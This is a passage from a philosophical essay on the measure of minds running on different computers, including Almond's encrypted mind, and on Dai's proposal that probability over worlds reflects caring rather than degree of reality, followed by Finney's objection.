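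Almond's encrypted mind falls somewhere in between. One layer of encryption doesn't necessarily lower the mind's measure on every machine, but five layers add 640 bits, which is enough to do so. Almond wanted to know how strongly a person should expect to see the blue ball after each small step, however, and this response doesn't answer that for the first few layers.

We would also have to say which machines are reasonable. The obvious reason to exclude the rigged computer is that its design includes a million random bits, but that makes it hard to describe only relative to machines we have already accepted, so the argument is circular. Müller's random walk was an attempt to avoid this circularity. The circularity may be tolerable in practice, just as we can agree that a million grains of sand make a heap without defining a heap. It is harder to tolerate if the amount of somebody's pain is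 supposed to be a fact, because a disagreement of 20 bits would leave open whether she has all of an experience or a millionth of it.

### Measure as caring

Dai suggests that we may be looking for the wrong kind of fact. His post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists several things a probability over possible worlds could mean. It might be how real each world is, but then it seems arbitrary that some worlds are more real than others, and before we observe anything, we have no information about whatever process makes them so. Or all the worlds might be equally real, and the probability might be how much a person cares about each.

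This second reading is possible because decision theory multiplies probabilities by values. Suppose one person thinks she is equally likely to be in A or B but cares four times as much about what happens in A. Another cares about both equally but thinks there is an 80% chance that she is in A. Both will accept a bet that gains 1 in A and loses 3 in B, and both will refuse if the loss is more than 4. We can't tell from their choices which of them has the unusual beliefs and which has the unusual values.

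If measure is a kind of caring, nobody has to find the correct reference machine. People who measure program length on U care more about the person in A, and people who measure it on V care more about the person in B. They also don't have to use program length at all. Dai told Christiano that people's values are complicated, so there is no reason for their measure of caring to be as simple as possible. A person could use program length to dismiss walls and still decide that a thick computer matters no more than a thin one. This resembles Tomasik's view that we decide how much to care about each interpretation, although Dai was still wavering between seeing measure as caring and seeing it as a degree of reality when he wrote to Christiano.

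Finney thought this gave people too much freedom. In *relevance of the real measure* (2001), he imagines someone who knows that outcome A is much more likely than outcome B but cares only about what happens if B occurs, so she bets everything on B. Finney grants that this is rational in a sense, but says it will have bad consequences in practice because she will probably experience A. He concludes that we can't set measure however we like.

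He is surely right about ordinary bets, where anyone can see how often each outcome occurs. It is less clear that the argument works for minds in different computers. To say that somebody will probably experience A, Finney needs an objective measure, and for the people in A and B there are no records we could use to determine whether U or V gives the right one. But Dai's alternative has a drawback for these people too. If one of them asks what she should expect to see when she opens her eyes, the only answer it provides is how much she, or anybody else, cares about each possibility.
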